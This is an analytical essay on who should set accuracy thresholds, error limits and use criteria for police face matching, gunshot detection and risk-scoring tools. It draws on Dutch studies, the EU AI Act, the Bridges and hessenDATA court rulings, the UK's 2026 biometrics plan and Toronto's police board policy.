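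The 95% figure was also a decade old by then. The association could enforce its acceptable-use policy but left each police agency to find and deal with misconduct, and at least one, in Carlsbad, reported no audits. So the vendor advertised an accuracy figure it wouldn't guarantee, the buyer didn't secure one in the contract, and the police agencies made stops using software with no guaranteed accuracy. African Americans were probably overrepresented in the database, because the county's police arrested them at a rate 202% above their share of the population. Errors were therefore likely to affect them more, and nobody had agreed on a limit.

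People who study public administration sometimes say that procurement can act as policy. A police force that buys a matching system also buys its default threshold, its list of categories and its definition of an error. If the software can't log alerts that officers dismiss, for example, the force can't later set a limit on them. A purchasing department can adopt such rules by accepting a tender, without the debate that a legislature would have to hold.

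A buyer can avoid much of this by writing its own requirements first, but that takes staff who know what to ask for. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Delft dissertation on how Dutch public bodies design such systems, Nouws (2026) found that many of these bodies don't see the need. Most of their staff regard an algorithm as simple automation that can be ordered as a product. Nouws calls this attitude a "procurement mind-set", a phrase from Mulligan and Bamberger, and reports that it persists even when a public body builds the software itself. Staff call the department that wants the system "the business", in English, and treat the in-house developers as its supplier.

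Nouws observed a group of public bodies drawing up policies for algorithms, then interviewed designers at two large municipalities, a province and a national agency. The systems included one that checked addresses to support fraud detection and one that selected benefit recipients for a meeting with a caseworker. The business side formally made the decisions, but its requests were often too vague to build from, so developers reworked them at a first meeting and ended up making many of the value choices. Privacy officers and lawyers tended to join late. One of them told Nouws that they couldn't stop a project because the business side held the money.

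Elected politicians could have stepped in, but officials described them as uninterested until a scandal broke. After that, the developers' main concern was avoiding bad publicity, which doesn't settle how many people the system may wrongly flag. Several organisations had introduced ethics assessments to fill the gap. A legal adviser who had to complete one felt unable to answer its questions, understandably, because a lawyer in a compliance team has no mandate to decide what a city owes its benefit claimants. Nouws heard all this from officials, and politicians might describe it differently.

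Nouws tested another arrangement in an exercise in one medium-sized municipality. Three local politicians wrote goals and limits for a system that would find households eligible for help with energy bills. Three officials then drew three possible designs, showing the software, the rules and the people involved, and marked the most important choices. Each group responded to the other's work. The drawings helped the officials understand one another, but the politicians still didn't have enough information to judge the designs, and the officials worried that politicians would meddle in expert work and slow it down. The exercise is only weak evidence about how councils would behave, because all the politicians came from left-wing parties and nothing real depended on the outcome, but it suggests that politicians can't set criteria well unless analysts do a lot of preparatory work for them.

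### Analysts who decide without meaning to

Analysts influence criteria long before anyone sets a threshold. Van der Voort, Klievink and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality and politics of algorithms*, tested the common idea that analysts supply facts and officials then decide. They looked at a crime dashboard in the Dutch city of Tilburg and a study of how international Milan was. A civic association wanted the Milan study ready before a mayoral election.

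Tilburg's dashboard combined city and police data to map burglary, robbery and theft by neighbourhood. The mayor, the police chief and the public prosecutor, who jointly decide on public safety, received regular updates from it. One official interviewed described showing it to them and telling the mayor where the city had to act to get results on street robbery. The advice may have been excellent, but the mayor was relying on a map that someone else had designed, which measured a neighbourhood's safety by its recorded crime. The map didn't show where residents felt unsafe, and the mayor sometimes overruled the dashboard for that reason.

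The Milan analysts had to define "international" before they could measure it. They split it into categories such as business and education, dropped sources that weren't comparable, and proposed ways to combine data from different areas and periods. The association's project leader objected that turning monthly figures into daily ones was manipulation, but abandoned comparisons in which Milan looked less international than other cities.

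Van der Voort and colleagues conclude that the analysts were "politically significant in all phases", from collecting data to presenting results, and that the people they served also steered the analysis towards their own ends. They caution that two cases can offer lessons but not proof. One of them took part in the Milan project as a mediator, which gave them access to 43 meetings but made detachment harder. Still, the Milan leader's behaviour suggests that taking these choices away from analysts would not be enough, because a police chief who picks the measure after seeing the results can pick whichever one looks best.

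If analysts had clear instructions, their influence would matter less. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) looked for such instructions, among other things, in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*. They interviewed twelve professionals at ten Dutch public organisations. Six worked for bodies that used machine learning, mostly as data scientists, and six for agencies that supervised its use. The interviewees described constant trade-offs. A more complex model may predict better but be harder to explain, and a team that leaves out data on gender to protect privacy can't check whether its model is sexist. They had no norm for when accuracy or explanation was good enough. One supervisor had come across a model in use despite very low accuracy.

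Delfos and colleagues then compared these accounts with system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of people, rules and machines together. Designers first state which losses they want to prevent, then the constraints the system must obey to avoid them. One such constraint is that a train may not move while a door is open. None of the interviewees described an explicit goal or constraint for their own systems. For a welfare score, a constraint might be that no payment stops until an official has spoken to the claimant.

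This finding is tentative because the interviewers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, so some people may have had a safety constraint and not mentioned it. But it fits what Nouws heard from a different set of designers. Analysts keep running into these questions midway through a project, with a deadline and no answer from anyone above them, rather than seeking control over them.

### Amsterdam's list of 600

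An operator and its partners can write precise criteria themselves, as they have in Amsterdam. Since 2010 the city has run the Top 600, a programme for people repeatedly involved in serious crimes such as robbery and burglary. Each person on the list gets a coordinator, who combines policing with help. According to the Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach*, the partner organisations in the city's Action Centre for Safety and Care jointly set the entry criteria, and analysts apply them about twice a year.

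For serious crimes like these, a person can qualify for the list with three or more arrests in five years, or with one arrest if they were also a suspect in at least 33 incidents over the same period. Either way, they must have recently been suspected of such a crime and have appeared before a prosecutor or similar official. The prosecution service adds its own test, which requires adults of 21 and over to have at least three convictions, one of them for a serious crime of this kind, and anyone younger to have one such conviction. People leave the list when they no longer meet the criteria, unless they have spent more than 180 days of the past two years in detention.

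The software only counts and compares lists, so a laboratory could confirm in an afternoon that it works. The difficult choices are all in the criteria. The register entry gives no reason for setting the threshold at 33 incidents, though a person with 32 may be just as dangerous, and the city has left the field for considerations blank. Should suspicions count at all, given that the police both generate them and use the list? A young man in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood will collect suspicions faster than one who does the same things elsewhere.

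A sister programme for people aged 12 to 23 has a less strict police test, but a young person must also meet at least three welfare criteria. These include repeated changes of school, truancy and involvement in a domestic violence incident, and the published wording doesn't distinguish children who were hit from children who did the hitting. The city may have good reasons for including them, since children in violent homes often need help. But people accountable to those families should decide whether to offer that help through a crime-prevention list.

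Amsterdam still does much better than New York or San Diego did. It publishes the numbers, so a resident, journalist or councillor can challenge them. Analysts, the person who compiles the file and the coordinator can each reverse a selection. The city names wrongly including people and wrongly leaving them out as the main risks, though it rates both as low. But nobody outside the partnership has to approve the criteria. The bodies that write them also supply much of the data and run the programme, so if they make the criteria too broad, the people selected have no representative in the decision.

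### How the EU divides the work

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is the most ambitious attempt so far to assign these jobs by law. It bans some uses and classifies others as high-risk, including most face matching by police and many tools that score individuals for crime risk or decide on benefits. A gunshot detector that doesn't identify people would probably fall outside the high-risk list.

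For high-risk systems, the provider, usually the vendor, does most of the work before launch. It must identify and reduce risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use, along with the measure behind it. This would have stopped FaceFirst from advertising accuracy it didn't promise to deliver, at least within the EU. But the lawmakers didn't say how much accuracy is appropriate for finding a robbery suspect, or how many false alerts a city may accept, so the vendor decides by default.

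The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor its performance. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, describing who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if things go wrong. This assessment comes after the vendor has declared the system's accuracy, and often after the purchase, so the operator may be able to do little about the risks except not use the system.

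Harmonised standards fill in the detail. The European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write these technical documents at the request of the European Commission. A vendor that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Vendors of face-matching systems have an even stronger incentive to follow them, because those that have applied the standards in full can check their own systems, while those that haven't must use an outside assessor. Vendors of crime-risk scores check their own systems in either case.

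The Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and the committees missed their 2025 deadline. Largely for that reason, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems that the Act lists by use, including those for law enforcement, biometrics and public benefits. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, police in EU countries depend mainly on data-protection law, national rules and whatever they put in their contracts.

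### Can a private committee decide what is fair?

Critics of this arrangement object that standards bodies are private associations. Their committees consist largely of experts whose employers pay for their time, and few charities or unions can send someone to years of technical meetings. This matters little when a committee is standardising screw threads, but much more when it has to decide how large a difference in false alerts between Black and white passers-by a vendor may treat as negligible. A parliament that leaves "appropriate" undefined in such a case hands the hardest part of its law to people voters cannot remove.

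Defenders reply that the Commission writes the request for a standard and decides whether to recognise the result. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, consumer and trade-union organisations have a right to take part, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards fall short. Vendors can also comply with the law in other ways. At least in the short run, the realistic alternative is that every vendor judges for itself, as ShotSpotter's sales department did. A committee that includes competitors and a few consumer advocates is likely to notice a formula that rewards false alerts.

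I find the reply convincing for methods of measurement but weak for limits. Almost any government would want the same rules for how to count a false alert, how many people a test needs and how to report results by ethnic group. But a committee that sets the permitted number of false alerts is weighing commuters stopped by mistake against victims whose attackers the camera misses. A right to lodge an objection with the Commission doesn't give either group much say in that decision.

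Professional bodies have the same limitation. The College of Policing's suggested ceiling of one false alert per thousand passers-by is useful because a force can't quietly set a higher one. But the college has no mandate from the people scanned to decide whether the ceiling should be lower.

### What technical people should be asked to settle

New York could have avoided much of its argument by asking engineers and statisticians narrower questions before signing, starting with what counts as a false alert. A statistician could have proposed classifying alerts as confirmed, disproved or unresolved, insisted that the score show the unresolved ones, and worked out how many of them detectives would need to re-examine to estimate the rest. Someone would still have to make a value judgment about how much effort the estimate is worth, but it would no longer be possible to report both 95% and 13%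 for the same month.

Specialists are also well placed to set test methods. Greene testified that ShotSpotter's 46 sensors in one San Francisco neighbourhood had not been retested since their installation almost a decade earlier, although buildings had gone up and trees had grown. An engineer knows that new buildings change how sound travels and can specify triggers for a new test that a councillor couldn't be expected to think of. The test should come from someone who doesn't gain from the result, because a vendor that designs and marks its own test has the same conflict of interest as a sales department writing a guarantee.

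Technical staff are also the people who can say what is feasible, and they should give a range of options. A vendor could offer a city several settings, each with its expected missed cases and false alerts, instead of recommending one. That would have helped in Manhattan, where ShotSpotter missed its 90% target in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. The company blamed noise, dense building and the construction of Harlem's streets. If its engineers had said beforehand that Harlem could have 80% detection with few false alerts or 90% with many, the police and the council could have chosen between them, and Harlem's residents would have known whom to hold responsible for the choice.

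## Which criteria must a legislature set itself?

Someone with public authority, not a vendor or analyst, has to decide how many innocent people the police may stop. An elected legislature is the obvious candidate, but no parliament can approve every watchlist. It has to leave some choices to ministers, regulators and police chiefs, and it is difficult to know which ones to keep. Courts in Britain and Germany have each answered part of that question, and a plan the British government announced in November 2026 would settle a little more of it.

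### Law, and whose law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and for a reason such as preventing crime. To meet the first condition, a law must be clear enough that people can work out roughly when the police may use a power on them, and a court can tell when the police have gone too far. A rule that leaves the use of a power entirely to officers' judgment fails this test, whether a legislature or another body wrote it.

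Under German constitutional law, it also matters who wrote the rule. The more heavily a measure weighs on basic rights, the more of it the elected legislature must settle itself. Legislators debate in public, the opposition can object, and voters can remove them. An agency that sets its own limits may end up fitting them to its workload, as Philadelphia's probation department did.

Clear rules and legislative approval are separate requirements. A police force can write a clear policy that no elected representative has read, and a parliament can pass a law too vague to limit anyone.

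### Who goes on the list, and where the van parks

South Wales Police used live face matching about 50 times at various public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force's watchlists included people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects, missing people, and people "simply of possible interest" to it for intelligence purposes.

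Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he passed within ten feet of the camera van in Queen Street, Cardiff, on 21 December 2017 without seeing any sign. The force was using three watchlists that day, one with a single person suspected of a serious crime, one with 382 people wanted on warrants, and one with 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software raised ten alerts, two of them false, and the eight correct ones led to two arrests. Bridges was on none of the lists. He was near the cameras again at a defence exhibition the following March, and with the support of the campaign group Liberty he asked the courts to rule the whole practice unlawful.

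A lower court rejected every part of his claim in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of his five grounds. On the most important, the judges held that officers had too much discretion to satisfy Article 8. Data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies all applied, but none gave clear guidance on where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The judges also found the force's data protection assessment deficient, because its writers had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy.

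The third successful ground concerned the legal duty of public bodies in Britain to consider whether a policy might discriminate. The lower court had excused the force because nobody had suggested in April 2017 that the software might be biased. The appeal judges saw no clear evidence that it was, but they held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out.

*Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) describes the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The ruling did not stop the police from using it. The judges issued a declaration of where the force had broken the law, and the force did not appeal. To continue lawfully, the force needed written limits on where it could use the technology and whom it could look for, a proper assessment, and enquiries into bias. Parliament didn't have to supply any of these, because the judges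 objected to a lack of guidance, which police bodies could write themselves. British Transport Police's 2026 policy, which lists the places where it may use cameras, is one such document.

So the ruling satisfied the demand for clarity but barely addressed who should write the criteria. Bridges also lost on proportionality, because the judges weighed the potentially great benefits of the cameras against their minor impact on him alone. That makes courts an awkward place to settle the matter, since a legislature can weigh the benefits against the impact on everyone the cameras scan, including the people officers stop by mistake.

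### Hesse's search engine for police files

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerns hessenDATA, a platform that the police in Hesse, the German state around Frankfurt, bought from the American company Palantir in 2017. It joined three separate police databases and added records of phone traffic, data from seized mobile phones and messages between police stations. The state government argued that officers had been missing warnings scattered across different systems. It pointed to the neo-Nazi group NSU, whose murders had exposed how poorly police forces shared information.

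Hesse's parliament had at least passed a section of police law specifically for its platform, hessenDATA, in 2018. Hamburg copied most of that section in 2019 but never used it. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of those cases they were trying to avert a danger. In the other 12,000 they were acting earlier, as a precaution against serious crimes that somebody might commit. Eleven people complained to the court, which ruled on the provision allowing those precautionary searches.

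The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the police had a legitimate reason to want the software, and that it could find things that less intrusive methods would miss. The judges objected to how little the law required of the police before they used it. How serious an intrusion is depends mainly on which data the police may feed in and what the software may do with them, and the law restricted neither. According to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), officers could build a comprehensive profile of someone "with just one click", and the software could lead them to mistake an innocent person for a suspect.

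From this the court derived a sliding scale, which the table below simplifies.

| What the law lets the software do | What must justify its use |
|---|---|
| Analyse wide-ranging data with open-ended methods, or rate how dangerous an individual is | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight |
| Analyse limited data with limited methods, so that the intrusion is less serious | Either an identifiable danger, where at least considerable crimes are at stake, or the protection of something as weighty as life |
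| Find only what officers could have found by hand, more slowly, or point to risky places without producing personal information | It may be enough that the police respect the purpose for which they collected the data |

An identifiable danger must rest on specific facts, not just general experience of crime. The police must say what kind of incident they expect, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and roughly who will be involved. On this scale Patrol-Wise, which predicts burglaries by street, would probably belong in the bottom row, and Avon and Somerset's scores for individual offenders near the top. Both systems are British, so the ruling doesn't bind the police who use them, but the scale gives a principled reason to treat them differently.

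Hesse's police told the court that in practice they were more careful than the law required. They ran a precautionary search only if someone had already committed a crime, or was suspected of one, and similar crimes seemed likely to follow. This did not make the law constitutional, because even that practice did not require an identifiable danger. The judges assessed everything the law permitted, including functions the software might gain later, so it did not matter that some of the most intrusive techniques were not yet available.

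### What the German legislature may delegate

Under the ruling, a legislature that wants to allow precautionary analysis before any identifiable danger exists must itself write the basic rules limiting the data and the methods. The law must specify which datasets may enter the platform and to what extent they may be added automatically, or at least ensure that published regulations contain general criteria for choosing them. It must keep out anything the police learned by bugging homes or hacking computers. Unless it restricts the data very tightly from the start, it must also limit access to qualified officers acting on stated grounds.

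The administration may then fill in organisational and technical details, which need frequent updates that parliament would struggle to keep up with. But it must set them out in advance in general written rules and publish these in a form the legislature lays down. Ordinarily, people challenge the police in court, and judges gradually make a broad power more precise. But someone whose name comes up in a database search usually doesn't find out, and so cannot sue. Bridges could sue because the police had parked a marked van in a shopping street.

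The court said less about errors. It held that an intrusion is more serious if the technology is error-prone and there are no safeguards for finding and correcting mistakes. For complex matching, the legislature might have to require the state to monitor the software's performance over time. The court left the details open because it did not need to settle them to decide the case. So even this court, which asks a great deal of legislators, did not tell them to set a maximum error rate in the statute.

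The court voided Hamburg's provision at once but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that the judges wrote themselves. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would endanger lives or the state. They had to explain each search in writing and leave out data from bugging, phone surveillance and undercover work. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that his state would seek a basis in its own police law for a similar system but gave no date for introducing it, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

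### What Britain plans

Until now, each police force in England and Wales has largely decided for itself whether to use face matching, where, and against whom. About 18 of the 43 forces use live face matching in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. General laws on data protection, equality and human rights apply, and several bodies each enforce part of them. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, called this framework "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Parliament had already written rules for DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office acknowledged in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*.

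That consultation opened on 4 December 2025 and closed on 12 February 2026. It asked which technologies and organisations a new law should cover, when those organisations should be able to use the technologies, and what safeguards and oversight were needed. The government replied on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The government intends to legislate for biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use them. The law would cover law enforcement and a limited range of safeguarding purposes in England and Wales.

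*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the accompanying Home Office announcement, says police would have to use face matching in an intelligence-led and proportionate way, and only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. According to the government response quoted in Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, anyone wanting to deploy it would also have to justify it by criteria in the law, including the seriousness of the crime, the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights.

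A single new regulator would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, check compliance and advise ministers on new technologies. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, it would have the power to pause deployments. The Home Office describes a weaker regulator, which could take enforcement action in extreme cases, and that could end with a court injunction against the police force. To stop the cameras this way, the regulator would have to apply to a judge and prove a breach.

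The government will consult the regulator in writing a statutory code of practice, with rules that all forces must follow. It also wants independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. That goes further than *Bridges*, which required only reasonable enquiries. But the National Physical Laboratory's work on live matching showed that a result holds only for the settings tested, so testing gives little assurance unless the police use the software as the laboratory did.

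| Decision | Who would make it under the November plan |
|---|---|
| Which bodies may use the technology, and for what broad purposes | Parliament, in the statute |
| What a force must consider before a deployment | Parliament sets criteria, and guidance adds detail |
| Whether forces must have independent bias tests | The government has promised a requirement, without saying whether it will be in the statute or the code |
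| Day-to-day standards for forces | The government, in the code, after consulting the regulator |
| Whether a force has complied | The regulator, with a court able to order a stop |
| Thresholds, tolerable error rates and maximum watchlist size | The government has not said |

Some of the last row may end up in the code, which could be a reasonable place for it. For now, though, a force that lowers its threshold would not clearly break any rule the government has described.

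### Seven questions and an unfinished bill

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Webster particularly welcomed the new body's compliance powers, the statutory code and the decision to go beyond the police. Webster had watched recent deployments and reported differences in practice between forces, which national rules could reduce.

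The statement then lists seven matters on which the plan lacks detail. Webster asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the law and which will go in the code, how necessity and proportionality will be measured, and who will decide whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable. Other questions concern how national standards will be created and whether the regulator will have enough money. Together, the questions concern who sets the criteria, and the government has yet to reply.

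In February Webster had proposed a stronger role for the regulator. According to Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*, an independent regulator would authorise high-risk uses in advance, and the law would define terms such as "serious harm" and "intrusiveness". Under the government's version, the regulator would mostly act after a force had gone wrong. Advance approval would be slower and need more staff, but it would catch a bad deployment before the cameras scanned anyone.

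Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes live face matching, is much more critical. It reported that its senior advocacy officer, Jasleen Chaggar, called it inadequate to answer public concern with codes that "offer little legal accountability if breached". Whether that is fair depends on the bill. If a court can grant an injunction for a breach of the code, the code will have some force, though a person wrongly stopped might still have no remedy of their own. Chaggar's stronger point is that the government compares face matching with DNA and fingerprints while proposing weaker legal protection for it.

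The government plans to put all this in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). It is taking evidence until 3 February 2027, so legislators may still influence the answers.

### Parking fines and expired visas

Jones told the BBC that she would not expect the police to use live face matching to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. But Biometric Update reports that the Home Office also plans to use the technology for "general immigration enforcement", and that the department's watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which the outlet describes as a civil matter. The Home Office promised that Webster's office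 would be among those overseeing this, but Webster told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted the office on the policy and that immigration was outside its remit.

There are arguments for treating a visa differently from a parking fine, since governments take border control more seriously than parking. But a minister drew one line in an interview and a department drew the other in a policy document, and either could be changed without a vote. Parliament doesn't need to understand similarity scores to decide whether a camera in a railway station should be used to look for people who have committed no crime. EU lawmakers made this kind of choice when they banned some police uses of AI outright.

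Photographs raise a similar problem. Merseyside Police have held off using face matching because they still have some 300,000 custody photographs that they should have deleted, Biometric Update reports. British police have struggled with unlawfully held images since a High Court ruling in 2012. Merseyside deserves credit for its caution, but another force could decide differently. In Germany, the legislature would have to say which data the police may use.

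In its response to the consultation, the British law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) argued that the law should cover any tool that identifies, classifies, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, including tools used by councils, the tax authority and the welfare department. The government's phrase, "biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies", probably leaves out a risk score that Avon and Somerset Police calculate from crime records. If so, someone with a high score would be less well protected than someone who walks past a facial recognition camera, although the score may have longer-lasting effects.

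If a law permits whatever a broad definition covers, a court may judge it by the most intrusive tool that fits, as the German ruling shows. A law can avoid this by defining its safeguards broadly and its powers narrowly, so that every profiling tool needs testing and published rules but the police can use only the kinds that Parliament has named. Webster's statement welcomes a commitment to let Parliament add new technologies later, which suggests that the government is considering a similar approach.

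### Slow, inexpert and stuck with old numbers

Critics of this approach can point out that Parliament has been very slow. The November plan came more than six years after *Bridges*. In the summer of 2026, Lord Foster of Bath, who chairs the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why it was "all taking so long" and why the government had let the police move from vans to fixed cameras in the meantime. Mahmood replied that a legal basis already existed, but that consistent use across 43 forces needed a robust framework, and that she wanted it to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

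A delay in legislating matters less if the police have to wait too. The German judges put Hesse's police under strict temporary conditions, which gave the police a reason to want the new law soon. The Scottish government intends to ensure that police face matching is lawful before deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). In England, forces have kept expanding their use of face matching while ministers refine the policy, so the delay puts no pressure on the police.

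However, waiting also harms people. The Home Office credits the fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Some of them would have stayed free for longer under a ban. Big Brother Watch has asked the government to halt the expansion until safeguards are in place. That would prevent fewer arrests than switching off every camera, because forces that already use the technology could continue.

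Few members of Parliament could say whether 0.64 is a sensible threshold. They would be unwise to try, because each algorithm needs its own threshold, and the Home Office expects forces to start adopting a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027. A statute that named a threshold could be out of date before the police had installed the software. Legislators can take advice on thresholds, but they already know enough to debate whether the police should scan a demonstration, or put a missing child on the same list as a murder suspect.

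A fixed error rate would last longer than a fixed threshold, but it would also become outdated. Parliament set Britain's drink-driving limit at 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in 1967, and the same limit still applied in England half a century later. Ministers could have changed it by regulation, so the power to update a limit does not guarantee that anyone will use it. If Parliament had written the College of Policing's ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by into law in 2022, the statutory limit in 2026 would have allowed more than five times as many false alerts as the live-matching software made in the National Physical Laboratory's test with 18,000 images.

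This is a good argument against one kind of criterion, but rules about uses, limits and procedures don't go out of date in the same way. A law could say which groups of people the police may look for, exclude photographs that a force should have deleted, and forbid an arrest on a face match alone. It could also require a written reason for every deployment and a test of the software at the settings the police will use. All of these rules would still apply after a change of vendor. Gikay recommends roughly this division, with general rules, oversight and key safeguards in an Act of Parliament and detailed rules for specific uses in secondary legislation.

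The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, wants much of the detail in the Act too. Several regulators will still have a say after the new body exists, and they could give the police contradictory instructions. According to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*, the office argued that more specific provisions would give the regulators the same text to work from. That is a reason to be precise about when and how the police may use the technology, which Parliament can do without choosing a threshold.

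Choosing the number is still a political decision if the statute leaves it out, and a regulator has no better claim to make that decision than a police chief. The statute can at least name the person who decides, make them publish the figure and their reasons, and let Parliament reject it. Under a rule like the German one, the police chiefs who reversed the Police National Database's threshold in 2024 would have had to publish the general criteria for the change. Anyone who objected could then have taken the matter to their member of Parliament.

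## What can police boards, city councils and ethics committees decide?

In February 2022, no law in Ontario or Canada fully governed police use of artificial intelligence (AI), so Toronto's police board adopted a policy setting its own conditions. The board's members are civilians, some elected and some appointed. In March 2025 it had seven members, including a deputy mayor and a city councillor. The board sets policy for the police, and the chief carries it out and reports back.

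Lorinc's *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools* traces the board's AI policy to public anger over Clearview AI, a company whose face-matching app searches photographs taken from social media. Toronto's police and many other forces had used the app without any rules. Toronto's police had also used a provincial grant to buy their own software for searching about 1.5 million booking photographs. They had run 2,591 searches before the board had any policy on AI, according to Biometric Update's *Toronto police using facial recognition as Canadian government ponders rules*.

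### Five risk classes

The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022) requires the chief to sort every new AI tool into one of five classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | What the chief must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Tools that predict whether a person or group will offend, mass surveillance, tools whose output no qualified person checks, data from illegal or unknown sources | Not buy or use it |
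| High | Face matching, tools that help identify people for arrest or questioning, tools that suggest where to send police, tools nobody can fully explain | Report to the board and get its approval first |
| Moderate | Tools trained on the force's own data, tools whose mistakes a human checker may struggle to notice | Report to the board and get its approval first |
| Low | Other tools that help staff make administrative decisions about the public | Tell the board and explain the rating |
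| Minimal | Everything else | No report to the board |

Avon and Somerset's offender scores and the HART tool in Durham, England, both predicted whether individuals would offend again, so a Toronto chief could not propose them. Patrol-Wise, which predicts burglaries street by street, is harder to classify. Kate Robertson, a human rights lawyer who co-wrote a submission on the draft, told Lorinc that the policy seems to ban the predictive software that was popular in cities like Los Angeles. But the policy puts tools that suggest where to send officers in the high-risk class, so a chief could argue that a burglary map rates streets, not people, and ask the board to approve it.

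Live face matching is also hard to classify. The ban on mass surveillance covers analysis of indiscriminately collected data on a "significant component" of a population. A camera van scans everyone who passes, but it is unclear whether the shoppers on one street are a significant component of Toronto's population.

Disagreements about errors can also resurface when a force assigns a tool to a risk class. In Toronto, a tool belongs in the extreme class, which is banned, if it is likely to affect people's rights through bias even after the force has tried to mitigate the problem. When British police chiefs lowered the threshold on the Police National Database in 2024, they knew this would produce more biased results. If the Toronto force did the same, its tool might be high-risk or banned, depending on how much remaining bias the force tolerates when it rates the tool.

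The policy's definition of "new" is usefully broad. It covers an old tool that the police want to use for a novel purpose or with substantially different data, and existing datasets that they want to link. Rotterdam would probably have needed a new assessment under such a rule before connecting its crowd monitor to social media.

### From proposal to second report

The chief must assess a tool's risk before applying for a grant, accepting a donation, signing an agreement or using the tool, whichever comes first. This order makes sense because a force that has already secured the money has a reason to rate the tool leniently.

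For a high-risk or moderate-risk tool, the chief then sends the board a report under sixteen headings. It covers the operational need, the source of the training data, the vendor's record, the cost, evidence of accuracy, and what the privacy commissioner, outside experts and affected communities said when consulted. The chief also proposes indicators for measuring whether the tool is achieving its purpose and having unintended effects.

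The board can order an independent review, ask for more analysis, allow a pilot within limits, or approve the tool and add its own conditions. The policy doesn't list refusal, but the chief can't buy or use the tool without the board's approval, so the board can refuse by withholding approval.

Once a high-risk tool approved by the board is in full use, the chief tracks the indicators for 24 months. The chief reports to the board within 15 months of full use and again within 27 months. For a moderate-risk tool, the chief tracks the indicators for 12 months and only the first report is due. The reports include the results of a public consultation held after the launch. After each report, the board decides whether the police may keep using the tool. The chief must also review high-risk tools at least every two years and moderate-risk ones at least every five, for as long as the police use them.

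These deadlines run from full deployment, so a long pilot postpones them unless the board sets others. The board discusses the reports in public, except for any legally confidential parts. Residents can submit complaints about a particular tool through the Toronto Police Services Board's web form, *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service*. Staff must alert the board if a complaint suggests that the police rated the tool's risk too low.

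### Accuracy without a number

Nobody in this process has to state how many errors are too many. The chief's evidence of accuracy must follow "industry standards", so the board has to rely on the same vendors and technical committees whose limits it might want to question. The board can also approve an indicator, which is only something to count, without deciding what count would end the use of the tool. A chief could propose tracking wrong leads from face matching and report 30 of them after 15 months, and the board's seven civilians would then have to decide at a meeting whether 30 is too many.

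It makes sense to leave numbers out of the general policy, because no single error limit would suit everything it covers, from fingerprint matching to automated phone lines. But the board could set a limit when it approves a particular tool. For face matching, it could set a maximum share of searches that point to the wrong person and require the tool to meet it in tests on the force's own photographs. The policy allows such a condition but doesn't require one, so Toronto will have a numerical limit only if a board member asks for one.

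Lorinc reports Robertson's criticism that the police don't have to seek independent verification that a system is reliable, necessary and proportionate. The policy gives them some reason to do so for moderate-risk tools, because a moderate-risk tool without independent validation is reclassified as high-risk and tracked for an extra year. High-risk tools without independent validation face no such penalty.

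### Four tools rated low

The policy also applied to tools the police already had. The chief had to list them, stop using any in the extreme class, and give the board a plan for each high-risk or moderate-risk one. Under the plan, the police would pause the tool within three months, evaluate the risk and ask the board for permission to continue using it.

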